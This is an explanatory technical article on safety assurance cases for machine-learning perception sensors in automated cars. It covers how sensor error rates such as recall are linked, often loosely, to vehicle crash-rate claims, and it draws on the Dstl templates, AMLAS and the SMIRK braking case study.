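# Assurance cases for machine-learning sensors: component claims, system claims and the argument between them

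## Machine-learning sensors and assurance cases

A machine-learning (ML) sensor is a sensing device combined with a trained model that turns its raw signal into statements about the world. For example, a camera with a pedestrian detector outputs a list of the people in view instead of only pixels. An assurance case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the structured safety case to the 1970s, and many industries now routinely write and review such cases. The practice developed for machinery and software whose makers could explain how each part worked. ML sensors fit it badly because nobody can yet explain a trained model in that way.

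### From the image to the brakes

In *Machine Learning Sensors* (2022), Warden, Stewart and colleagues proposed building such sensors as sealed modules. Their example is a person detector with three pins, for power, ground and a signal that goes high while someone is in view. A buyer would need only the datasheet. A pedestrian detector in a car is harder to package this way, because its output is too rich for one pin and its model often runs on a computer elsewhere in the vehicle. The camera and model should still be treated as one component, because cameras differ in resolution, shutter time and white balance, and a model trained on one camera's pictures will probably make more mistakes with another's. An accuracy figure is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the camera.

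*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator and whose code and safety case anyone may reuse. Its detector is a neural network of the widely used YOLO family. The network divides each camera image into a grid, and each cell proposes boxes around possible objects, with a confidence score and a class such as "pedestrian" for each box. A clean-up step then removes duplicate boxes, and the remaining boxes form the object list. The camera takes many images a second, and each image together with its object list is called a frame.

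In a typical self-driving car, a tracker then links the boxes around the same person in successive frames and estimates where that person is heading. The tracks feed a model of the car's surroundings. A planner uses this world model to choose an action, and a controller works the brakes. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides the system mainly into perception, which builds the world model, and action, which relies on it. Conventional software can check a planned manoeuvre against the world model, but if the pedestrian is missing from that model, the manoeuvre passes the check and the car drives on.

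### Behaviour learned from examples

Developers train a pedestrian detector on images in which the pedestrians are already marked, rather than writing rules for recognising them. The training procedure adjusts the neural network's internal weights, which may number in the millions or billions, until its output agrees with the marks. In a set of argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) note that engineers use ML to recognise objects in live images because the task cannot be specified in detail.

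*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out that "identify pedestrians" is a good requirement and that engineers can trace it to the hazards it addresses, but it is hard to specify what a pedestrian is. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts with the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", and ends up replacing "pedestrian" with "person" to get nearer to the intent. The dictionary definition excludes someone in a wheelchair, for whom the car must also stop. Even "person" doesn't settle what the detector should do with a statue, a reflection in a shop window or a pair of legs below a parked van.

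Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, reject the use of training images as the specification, because a specification covers an unlimited range of inputs, while a training set is finite and may not be representative. The *White Paper* counts the dataset as part of the specification and therefore demands that it be correct, complete and representative. The two positions differ less than they seem to. Developers can specify what the dataset must contain and check that it does, but the dataset cannot determine the right answer for an image that nobody collected.

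Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how this affects checking under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for automotive electronics and software, which lists 83 methods for developing and checking software. They counted how many of the checking methods remain usable, giving more weight to those the standard recommends more strongly. If engineers can read the implementation but have no specification, about half of the verification methods and about half of the testing methods remain usable. If they have a specification but cannot read the implementation, only 26% of the verification methods remain usable, against 97% of the testing methods. A neural pedestrian detector has no specification, and engineers cannot read its implementation. They ordinarily find faults in a braking controller by reading its code line by line, but in the detector they would find only numbers, so its assurance relies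 mostly on tests. Researchers have tied some learned concepts to particular groups of artificial neurons, but Bloomfield and Rushby judged in 2024 that this was still some way from the understanding that assurance needs.

### Counting errors

Suppose a set of test frames contains 100 pedestrians. The detector reports 95 pedestrians, of which 87 are real and 8 are other things, such as lamp posts and shadows. The 13 pedestrians it missed are false negatives, and the 8 mistaken reports are false positives. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports, here 87 of 100, or 87%. Precision is the share of its reports that are real objects, here 87 of 95, or about 92%.

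Both figures depend on choices that the percentages don't show. A reported box usually counts as matching a real pedestrian if it overlaps enough with the hand-drawn box, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If ten of the 87 matches overlap only loosely, a stricter criterion turns each of them into both a miss and a phantom. Recall then drops to 77% and precision to 81%, with the same detector and the same images. Developers also choose how confident the network must be before a box counts as a report, and a lower threshold usually means fewer misses but more phantoms. The 100 pedestrians are counted by appearance in a frame, so recall is the same whether one man is missed in thirteen consecutive frames or thirteen people are missed once each.

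Nobody can compute these figures while the car is driving. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) explains that the car has no correct labels to compare its detections with, so it can look for errors only indirectly, for instance by comparing one sensor with another or checking whether an object's motion is physically possible.

A false negative is a sensor error, whereas a hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm, such as a car following another too closely. A false negative may create no hazard if the missed pedestrian is behind a railing on the pavement, but it may be fatal if she is on a crossing. ISO 26262 deals with hazards that arise from malfunctions. This leaves a large gap for ML sensors, since a detector that misses someone at dusk may be working as built. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise from a system's limits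 when nothing has broken.

Whether an error matters also depends on the operating domain, which is the set of places, weather, traffic and other conditions the system is meant to work in. A narrow domain makes the argument easier, though not short. Borg and colleagues gave SMIRK a deliberately minimal domain, and its safety case was still large. The method they followed, AMLAS from the University of York, produces 34 separate items of safety evidence for one ML component.

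### The parts of an assurance case

A developer who wants to rely on the 87% has to show, among other things, that the test was sound. "The test was sound" is a claim, a statement that is either true or false. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Assurance 2.0*, work through nearly this claim for ordinary software and support it with three subclaims, which carry over to a detector as follows:

- the means of judging the outputs is sound (for a detector, the boxes drawn by hand around the pedestrians);
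- the test procedure is sound;
- the tested software is the software that will run in the car.

The argument is the reasoning that leads from these subclaims to the claim above them. Evidence is any observation, measurement or experiment that supports the lowest-level claims, such as a record of a second team redrawing the boxes on a sample of images and getting the same result. A side claim justifies a step of the argument; here, the side claim is that nothing apart from these three things could have spoiled the test.

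The three subclaims logically entail that the test was sound only when combined with the side claim; otherwise they merely make it likely. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want every step to entail its conclusion, because a step that only suggests its conclusion can leave a safety flaw undetected. Someone must then defend the side claim, and for a learned component that can be the hardest part of the case.

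A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. Suppose the second team checked the boxes for last year's version, when the requirement covered only adults, and this year's version must detect children too. The old check then gives no support for the children's boxes. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater. Now suppose an audit of the test images finds six more pedestrians whom both the people drawing the boxes and the detector had missed. Recall falls from 87% to 82% (87 of 106). This is a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the claim is false.

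There is a simple way to put the undercutting case in numbers. For a claim *c* and evidence *e*, one measure of the weight of the evidence is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)],

where P(e | c) is the probability of obtaining the evidence if the claim is true. If last year's check would have gone equally well whether or not the children's boxes are any good, the two probabilities are equal and the weight is zero. If they were 0.9 and 0.1, it would be 0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise assessors to make this comparison in words, without pretending to know the probabilities.

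Developers must address each defeater. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a scheme in which an open defeater leaves the node it attacks unsupported, along with every claim that depends on that node, up to the top. If investigation confirms the doubt, the developers must repair the case, and perhaps the system, or openly accept the flaw as a tolerably small residual risk. If investigation refutes the doubt, the defeater can stay on file as a record for later reviewers. Developers can game the scheme by listing and refuting many weak objections, which makes a case look stronger than it is. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore asks anyone who adds or dismisses a defeater to record its severity and their rationale.

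### Two notations and five blocks

Engineers usually draw assurance cases as trees, in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. It calls claims "goals", reasoning steps "strategies" and items of evidence "solutions", and also has symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. The safety consultancy Adelard developed the other notation and describes it in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. That notation uses the three terms in the title. The choice of notation matters little for the reasoning, and SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) warns that putting an argument into GSN does nothing to establish its truth.

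*Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) refines CAE with five standard steps, derived from a study of how real cases are structured. The steps are shown here with examples for a car that brakes for pedestrians.

| Block | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Safe around pedestrians" becomes a maximum number of collisions per million miles in a stated operating domain |
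| Decomposition | Splits a claim over parts, hazards or periods of time | "All hazards are under control" becomes one claim for each hazard |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent | A claim about the detector in the car becomes a claim about the identical detector on a test bench |
| Calculation | Computes or proves one value from others | The chance of braking in time follows from figures for detection and stopping distance |
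| Evidence incorporation | Attaches a result to the claim it directly supports | The test log shows 87 of 100 pedestrians reported |

Each block needs its own side claim. Decomposition over hazards, for example, needs the claim that the analysts found all the hazards and considered them both singly and in combination. In a typical case, concretion comes near the top and evidence at the bottom, where Bloomfield and Rushby separate claims about something measured from claims about something useful. A measured claim might be "The detector reported 87 of 100 pedestrians in this test", and the corresponding useful claim would be "The detector will report about 87% of the pedestrians it meets in use". Getting from the first to the second takes a separate step with its own justification, which for an ML sensor has to address the operational profile, the probability of each possible input occurring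 in use.

### One part and the whole

An ML sensor in a car involves two assurance cases. The component case covers only the sensor, and might include a claim that the sensor reports at least 87% of pedestrians in a stated operating domain. The system case covers the vehicle, and its top claim is about harm. A linking argument has to derive the claim about harm from claims about sensor errors.

Engineers normally set the sensor's targets by working down from the system. As *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes, they start from the system's safety requirements, analyse how the component could contribute to each hazard, and derive the component's own requirements from that analysis. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), these can be written as a contract under which the component must reach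 a stated performance as long as its inputs satisfy stated assumptions. In the safety case, engineers then have to argue in the opposite direction, from a component that meets its requirements to a system that is safe. This is harder because safety is what *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) calls an emergent property, meaning that it comes from the parts working together in their surroundings rather than from any single part.

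A claim about a component can hold while the claim about the system fails. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the radar registered her 5.6 seconds before impact and the lidar 5.2 seconds before, but her label kept changing between vehicle, bicycle, "other" and "unknown", and the tracker never established a trajectory for her. If the only measure had been whether the sensors registered an object, this would have counted as a success. Conversely, a detector that misses a pedestrian in an occasional frame may be adequate if the tracker bridges the gap.

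One approach is to give the learned component no credit and base the system case on guards, which are separate functions that monitor the sensor, its inputs or its outputs and trigger a safe response when a limit is crossed. Bloomfield and Rushby tend to favour this approach. It works for a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace, because ordinary navigation equipment can monitor the drone's position. A guard for a car in traffic needs the locations of pedestrians, and for anything subtler than emergency braking it will probably need ML to get them. The system case therefore has to include some evidence about learned perception, and the problem is to determine what a recall of 87%, measured on one component with recorded images, contributes to a claim about how often the car will hit someone.

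## What is claimed of the sensor, the guarded sensor and the whole system

In their templates for Dstl, Bloomfield and colleagues give example claims for a self-driving car at three levels: the ML sensor alone, the sensor combined with guards and other information, and the whole vehicle. They call the examples "rather speculative" and offer them partly to show how far the usual ML measures are from what a safety case needs.

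### The sensor alone

Some of the evidence about the sensor comes from COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs of everyday objects. The detector YOLOv3 processes at least 20 of these images a second with a mean average precision of at least 0.5, a score that averages precision over many confidence thresholds, object classes and matching criteria. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this as evidence that the software is well made and fast enough. They doubt it can support a claim about a particular application, because the photographs are unlikely to represent the places where the car will drive.

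The rest comes from training and testing YOLOv3 on images of traffic lights, where it reaches a recall of at least 0.87 and a precision of at least 0.85. The resulting claim is that it correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. Two further claims are that the lights in the dataset are representative of those the car will encounter, and that retraining the general-purpose model has not made it worse.

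Recall is a share of lights, so restating it as "87% of images" changes the unit. If every image showed two lights and the detector had an independent 13% chance of missing each one, it would find both lights in 76% of the images and at least one in 98%. The two figures agree only if each image shows a single light, or if the detector always finds or misses all the lights in an image together. A driver cares about whether the car finds the light for its own lane in time to stop, which neither figure quite measures.

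### The sensor with guards and other information

At the next level, the sensor has several frames in which to find an object, and the system may also use a map, satellite positioning or a second sensor. One example claim is that the tracking system identifies 80% of pedestrians who are visible for at least one second. The evidence comes from a tracker called Person of Interest, which tracked 41% of the people in MOT16, a public set of street videos, and lost 19%. The 80% apparently comes from subtracting that 19% from the total.

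That is a generous reading of the result. In MOT16 scoring, a person counts as lost only if the tracker followed them for less than 20% of their time in view, and as tracked only if it followed them for more than 80%. 40% of people fall in between. The average person in these videos is in view for 240 frames, so the tracker could miss someone for the first 180 frames, follow them for the last 60, and still have that person count towards the 80%. Counting only people who were followed for more than 80% of their time in view would lower the figure to 41%. Bloomfield and colleagues add that the importance of one second depends heavily on the car's speed. A car covers 14 metres in that time at 50 km/h and 31 metres at 110 km/h.

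The claim that the system detects every red light from further away than the car's stopping distance is closer to what a safety case needs. In the supporting test, the system found all the red lights within 1.6 seconds and at a distance of at least 80 metres. With a one-second delay and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car needs about 72 metres to stop from 80 km/h and about 88 metres from 90 km/h. The test therefore supports the claim at 80 km/h but contradicts it at 90 km/h. On a slippery road that halves the braking, the car needs about 121 metres even from 80 km/h.

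A third example combines YOLOv3 with satellite positioning and a map of known traffic lights. The claim, made with 60% confidence, is that the system correctly identifies 95% of the traffic lights in Vitoria. It depends on the car driving itself only in that city and on the maps being up to date. The system found every light in the test, but a small test is enough for 60% confidence. If each light counts as an independent trial, it takes 18 lights without a miss, compared with 59 for 95% confidence.

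### The vehicle

The claim about the vehicle is that it will average at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. The evidence is 110 disengagements in 1.4 million miles. A disengagement is a switch from self-driving to manual control during a road test, because the system detected a problem or the safety driver took over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles used to require companies to report them. The numbers match the self-driving company Waymo's figures in The Robot Report's *Self-driving vehicles drove nearly 2.9M test miles in California* (2020), which were 110 disengagements in 1,454,137 miles between December 2018 and November 2019, or 76 per million miles.

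Bloomfield and colleagues don't show how they got from 76 to 89, but a standard calculation reproduces the figure. Suppose that disengagements occur independently and at a constant average rate, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. The 95% upper limit is the expected number μ at which a count of 110 or fewer would have a probability of only 5%:

Σ (from k = 0 to 110) e^(−μ) μ^k / k! = 0.05

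This gives μ ≈ 128.9, and dividing by 1.454 million miles gives 88.6 per million miles. The result is a limit on crashes only if every disengagement counts as a crash.

That assumption overstates the car's collision rate. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves cite Waymo simulations in which about one in five manual disengagements would have ended in a collision without the driver. Applying this ratio to all 110 disengagements gives 22 collisions and an upper limit of about 22 per million miles. This is still far above the rate for human drivers, which they put at about 2 crashes per million miles in one place and 4.7 in another.

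Other assumptions favour the car. A failure that neither the system nor the driver noticed was not counted, and some companies left out manual disengagements that they considered unnecessary. The calculation also assumes that the vehicle stayed the same all year, although companies alter their software during testing. The reports do not record the type of road, and motorways probably produce fewer disengagements than crowded city streets. Waymo objected to the measure on similar grounds. In a statement reproduced in The Robot Report, it said that its Californian driving was mainly for engineering development and that most of its large-scale driving was in Phoenix.

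Few people would now base a safety claim on this measure. Kyle Vogt, the founder and chief technology officer of Cruise, called it "a myth" that disengagements show whether a vehicle is ready for commercial use (Claims Journal, 2020). The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has since dropped the requirement to report disengagements, in rules it adopted on 28 April 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2026). The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably. This may not cover a detector that misses a pedestrian while working as built.

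### Different units, failures and conditions

| Claim | Unit | What counts as a failure | Conditions behind the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor: finds traffic lights in 87% of images that contain them | Image (the underlying recall is per light) | No sufficiently overlapping box around a light | Images like those in the test set |
| Guarded sensor: identifies 80% of pedestrians visible for at least one second | Person | Tracker follows the person for less than a fifth of their time in view | Public street videos |
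| Guarded sensor: detects all red lights beyond stopping distance | Light | System finds the light too late for the car to stop | The test drives, at speeds and on surfaces that allow stopping within 80 metres |
| Vehicle: at most 89 crashes per million miles | Mile | A crash, with every disengagement counted as one | One company's Californian test roads, software and safety drivers |

The three figures come from different systems, so nobody could have derived the last from the other two. The 87% is for YOLOv3 on traffic-light images, the 80% is for a pedestrian tracker on a research benchmark, and the 89 is for Waymo's cars with whatever detectors they carried that year.

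Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) object to this gap in *The missing link*. They quote the 87% and the 89 crashes side by side and point out that the templates don't address how the detector's performance affects the crash rate. They propose a linking argument that derives a bound on crashes from error rates in single frames.

The objection is correct, though Bloomfield and colleagues had already conceded much of it. They write that the measures at each level are hard to compare and combine, and they list the lack of validated models for inferring a sensor's reliability among the defeaters, with "further research needed" as part of the remedy. They also describe their templates as scaffolding for the user's own reasoning. But someone who fills in the templates with the example claims gets a case that appears to connect all the levels but lacks the central step.

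The same 87% detection rate can imply very different crash rates, depending on that step. For a rough calculation, suppose a car meets one red light per mile. If the detector misses 13% of the lights outright and every miss leads to a crash, the car crashes 130,000 times in a million miles. Now suppose instead that the detector has 20 frames of each light, that it misses the light in 13% of frames, independently, and that the car stops if it detects the light in any of them. The probability of missing a light altogether is then 0.13^20, about 2 in a billion billion, and crashes from missed lights practically disappear.

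Measuring crashes directly lets a developer do without a linking argument only while the software stays the same. About 1.5 million miles without a crash would support a claim of at most 2 crashes per million miles with 95% confidence, but Bloomfield and colleagues note that all the miles must be driven with the same version of the software. Salay and colleagues expect developers to retrain perception components frequently. Each new version would need its own 1.5 million miles unless the developer had a linking argument from what had changed in the sensor to what would change on the road.

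### The premises of the inference

Neither group lists everything that the inference from sensor to vehicle needs, but the examples make it possible to reconstruct the list. Suppose that a sensor has met its requirement in tests. A claim about the car's crash rate follows only if:

1. the sensor requirement captures what the hazard depends on;
2. the sensor's errors combine over time as the developers assume;
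3. the tests match the conditions of use;
4. the rest of the system reacts to the sensor's output as the developers assume;
5. sensors and guards do not fail together more often than the developers assume;
6. the evidence is strong enough for the stated confidence.

If the requirement leaves out something the hazard depends on, the sensor can pass and the car can still be dangerous. Further testing against the same requirement won't reveal the problem. For instance, a requirement on recall treats all missed traffic lights alike. In one experiment that Bloomfield and colleagues review, most errors were missed lights, and misses were far more common when the light was far away. A car with a map may be able to handle these misses safely by assuming that any light on the map it fails to detect is red. That doesn't help if the detector reports a red light as green, so Bloomfield and colleagues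 suggest a separate claim about how often that happens.

The effect of a perception failure on safety also depends on speed and place. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) compares the effect of the same probability of failure, one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, in different driving states. Failure reduces safety more on the open road than at an intersection when driving is fast, and the reverse is true when it is slow. Two detectors with the same overall failure rate could therefore produce different crash rates, depending on the driving states in which they fail.

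The assumption that errors are independent from frame to frame can be wrong by a much larger factor. One tracker in the MOT16 comparison missed about 24% of the appearances of people in the videos. If it had missed people at random in each frame, it would hardly ever have lost anyone for more than 80% of their time in view, but it lost 22% of people for that long. Bloomfield and colleagues infer that a detector may go on missing the same objects, which casts doubt on any benefit from looking at several frames. Salay and colleagues explain that errors due to rain may be independent between frames, but if an oncoming car's surface reflects badly, the detector will probably misplace that car in every frame. In the red-light example, suppose that 1% of lights are of a kind the detector never finds. The probability of missing a light altogether then rises from 2 in a billion billion to at least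 1 in 100.

If the tests don't match the conditions of use, the 87% doesn't support a claim about how the sensor performs on the road. Another traffic-light detector that Bloomfield and colleagues discuss had an average precision of 0.85 on German images, 0.51 on American ones and 0.55 on Brazilian ones. Its developers had trained it on images from all three countries, so including a country in the training data did not ensure good performance there.

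Salay and colleagues state that their bound on crashes holds only if all the other components work as designed. If the camera can fail, for example, the developers must add its failure rate to the calculation. Even an adequate detector could lead to crashes if the planner ignores a pedestrian until the detector has reported her in several consecutive frames. Developers can avoid relying on the car's reactions by counting every dangerous misperception as a crash, as *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) does for one driving scenario. It assumes that the scenario arises every 500 metres and estimates that a dangerous misperception occurs in about 23% of cases, which implies a crash about every 2.2 kilometres. Nobody could put a car on the road with that claimed crash rate, so the developers would need evidence of how often the car avoids a crash despite a misperception.

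Adding sensors helps only to the extent that their failures don't coincide. One example claim in the templates is that two cameras will both miss a vehicle with a probability of 2%. Each camera misses 15% of vehicles, so the probability is about 2% (0.15 × 0.15) if they fail independently. If they always fail together, for example because of low sun or an unusual vehicle shape, the probability is 15% and the second camera adds nothing. Similarly, if a guard fails in the same situations as the sensor, the crash rate approaches that of the unguarded sensor. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, therefore advise developers not to assume independence and to base estimates of correlated failure on experiments where possible.

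If the evidence is weak, the claim about crashes may still be true, but the developers aren't entitled to the confidence they state. Being 60% confident in a claim about traffic lights doesn't, on its own, justify being 95% confident in a claim about crashes. Doubts about separate premises can also add up. If the developers are 95% sure of each of the first five premises, the probability that all five hold could be as low as 75%. To be 95% sure of all five, however the doubts are related, they would need to be about 99% sure of each.

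## Turning a system hazard into a requirement on the sensor

Engineers derive a sensor's requirement in four steps, so that the requirement captures what the hazard depends on. They identify a hazard, state what the whole vehicle must do about it, decide which part of that the sensor must do, and express that part as a property they can measure on a trained model.

### From a missed stop sign to a score

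In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) work through these steps for a self-driving car that must obey stop signs. The hazard is that the car misses a sign and enters a junction at speed. No car will obey every sign, so the engineers set a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, for instance by comparing the car with a careful and competent human driver. They then divide this by the expected number of stop signs in 1,000 miles to get the permissible probability of missing any one sign.

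Next comes allocation to the detector. The camera supplies many frames of each sign, and the car must recognise the sign early enough to stop without harsh braking. Taking account of the frame rate, the decision software, the car's top speed and its braking on a bad road, Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements:

- the detector finds a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres;
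- the probability that it reports a stop sign where there is none is below 1% in each frame;
- it places signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

These requirements could apply to any detector, whether or not it uses ML. For the trained model, Paterson and colleagues convert them into a single threshold, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs, which the model must reach across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obscuration and damage.

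The conversions lose information. Paterson and colleagues give no figure for the permissible misses per 1,000 miles, so nobody can check whether 95% of frames is enough. A detector that missed one sign in twenty in every frame and found all the others in every frame would reach about 95%, but the car would run one stop sign in twenty. At ten frames a second, the false-alarm limit allows a phantom stop sign every ten seconds on average, which is tolerable only if the decision software ignores phantoms that last a single frame.

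The final score is also a looser test than the requirements behind it. A detector that finds signs in 92% of frames and never raises a false alarm can score 0.92, which passes the 0.90 threshold but fails the 95% requirement. Paterson and colleagues say that developers must justify the threshold against all three requirements, which they couldn't do for a threshold of 0.90.

### What AMLAS assumes

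The stop-sign example illustrates AMLAS, the York method that Borg and colleagues followed for SMIRK. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Scoping: allocate system safety requirements to the ML component.
2. Requirements: translate them into measurable requirements on the model.
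3. Data: specify, collect and check the images for training and testing.
4. Learning: train the model and test it during development.
5. Verification: test it independently on images that played no part in its development.
6. Deployment: integrate it into the system and test the result.

The top claim of the scoping argument is that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in a defined environment. Developers support this claim with separate arguments about how they developed the component and how they deployed it. They also state an assumption, labelled A1.1, that the system safety process identified the right requirements. Hawkins and colleagues put the argument and evidence for A1.1 in the safety case for the whole system, not in the component case. York has a separate method for the system case, called SACE. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International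 Programme launch new guidance* describes SACE as the first detailed process for building a safety case for an autonomous system.

A developer can therefore complete all six stages with the wrong requirements for the detector. Stage 2 offers some protection, because developers must show that the measurable requirements preserve the intent of the allocated ones. Hawkins and colleagues name two common ways to do this, expert review and simulation of a system that meets the requirements. Simulation can be more thorough if the developers use an artificial sensor that drops as many frames and misplaces people by as much as the requirements allow. If the simulated car still stops in time, they have evidence that the requirements are strict enough, not just that one good detector works.

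### Dividing up a tolerable hazard rate

Engineers commonly use a fault tree to get from a tolerable hazard rate to a figure for each part. They put the hazard at the top and work down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Where any one of several failures is enough, they add the probabilities, which is approximately right when these are small. Where several failures must coincide, they multiply the probabilities, provided the failures are independent.

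As an invented example, suppose the developers of a car tolerate one failure to brake for a pedestrian in 10 million hours of driving, and a pedestrian is in the car's path once every 100 hours. The car may then fail in 10 of every million such encounters. It fails if the planner or the brakes fail, or if the camera and the radar both miss the pedestrian. If the developers allow the planner and brakes 2 failures per million between them, 8 per million remain for detection. The camera's and radar's probabilities of a miss must then multiply to 8 in a million, and many pairs of figures do that:

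| Radar | Radar misses | Camera may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1 pedestrian in 2,500 | 1 in 50 |
| Good | 1 in 500 | 1 in 250 |
| Poor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,250 |
| None | – | 1 in 125,000 |

All four designs give the same hazard rate. The tree fixes only the product, so the engineers choose the split according to cost and what they can demonstrate. Showing with 95% confidence that the camera misses at most 1 pedestrian in 50 takes about 150 independent encounters without a miss, while showing that it misses at most 1 in 125,000 takes about 375,000. Hawkins and colleagues therefore tell developers to account for backup from non-ML parts and any human overseer, while allowing for people's tendency to trust automation too much. If an alert driver caught half the pedestrians that both sensors missed, the camera could miss twice as many.

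A supplier's claim that a camera "meets its requirement" means little unless we know how the system requirement was divided among the sensors. In a car with no radar, a camera designed to work alongside the very good radar would miss pedestrians 2,500 times as often as allowed.

Allocation also needs a boundary between the parts, and some newer driving systems hardly have one. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) analyses the hazards of SimLingo, in which one model combines perception, language and driving actions. One function it lists is to process camera information "properly". Such a model need not produce a list of detected objects, which is where missed pedestrians would be counted.

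### SMIRK's requirements and results

Borg and colleagues took this approach for SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system, but did not start from a tolerable hazard rate. They required SMIRK to start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Their hazard analysis found two ways to violate this requirement, which were missing a pedestrian and braking for something else ("ghost braking"). They rated missing a pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but judged that the driver could control it by braking, whereas the driver would have no chance of counteracting ghost braking.

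SMIRK acts when its radar reports an object that the car would hit within 4 seconds. At the maximum speed of 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in that time, close to the 80 metres in most of the requirements. SMIRK then passes the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a "safety cage" checks whether the image resembles the training data. The cage uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses images and then rebuilds them, and that rebuilds unfamiliar images badly. If the image passes this check and a few common-sense rules, such as that a pedestrian can't be in mid-air, SMIRK brakes with full force.

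The engineers who ran the independent tests had not helped develop the model. They used 208,884 simulated images of a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker and two kinds of geometric shape, none of which had appeared in training.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
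| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also had to place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position, and its largest error was 12.8 cm. It had to process at least 10 images a second, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds.

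Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but this depends on which limit applies to the five-frame sequences. The written requirement allows 1% of these sequences to contain more than one miss, while the test report allows 3%. Under the written limit, the detector alone fails on false positives and the detector with the cage fails on missed frames, so neither version meets all the requirements.

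The cage causes most of the misses. It rejected 2,762 correct detections, and 92% of them were of the construction worker, probably because the people in the autoencoder's training images wore casual or business clothes. With the cage switched on, SMIRK missed him in 3.8% of his images and the woman in 0.1% of hers, a difference that a requirement on the average miss rate doesn't reveal.

Missing one frame in five can be dangerous, because SMIRK treats any object that the cage has rejected once as an anomaly from then on, even if the cage would accept it in later frames. A single rejection therefore cancels automatic braking for that person and leaves the driver to brake. To match the hazard, the requirement would have to limit the share of people whom the cage ever rejects, rather than the share of frames missed.

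The false-positive limit has a different weakness because it depends on the mix of test images. It allows 158 false positives in the 158,066 images from within 80 metres. Only 5,880 of those images contain no pedestrian, so the detector could mistake something else for a person in 2.7% of them and still pass. On a road where most objects ahead of the car are not people, the same detector could exceed the limit many times over. Some false positives are harmless, though. Many in the tests were poorly fitted boxes around a real child, and braking for the child would have been correct.

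Borg and colleagues also tested the whole system in 25 pedestrian scenarios. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking barely slowed it. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before impact. A better detector would not have prevented either collision. SMIRK still met its system requirement, which requires it to start braking but not to avoid a collision. In 13 further scenarios with geometric shapes, SMIRK never braked.

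These tests don't establish that the sensor requirements are strict enough, because Borg and colleagues did not simulate a sensor that only just met them. The detector they tested had position errors of a few centimetres, while the requirement allows 50. They checked the requirements through a formal inspection, in which reviewers from several organisations read the document separately and then compared their findings.

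The SMIRK safety case leaves several matters to the system case. Following AMLAS, it assumes that the requirements allocated to the detector are correct, citing its hazard analysis in support. The detector's requirements apply only after the radar has reported an object, so the system case must cover pedestrians whom the radar misses. It must also show that the driver will brake when the cage rejects an image, and that SMIRK works safely alongside the car's other driver-assistance systems.

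Borg and colleagues took the 93% limit from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked that it was workable for SMIRK, first in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. They adapted several other limits from an earlier study of pedestrian crossings. They did not derive the numerical limits from a tolerable number of collisions.

### Fifty metres and fifty centimetres

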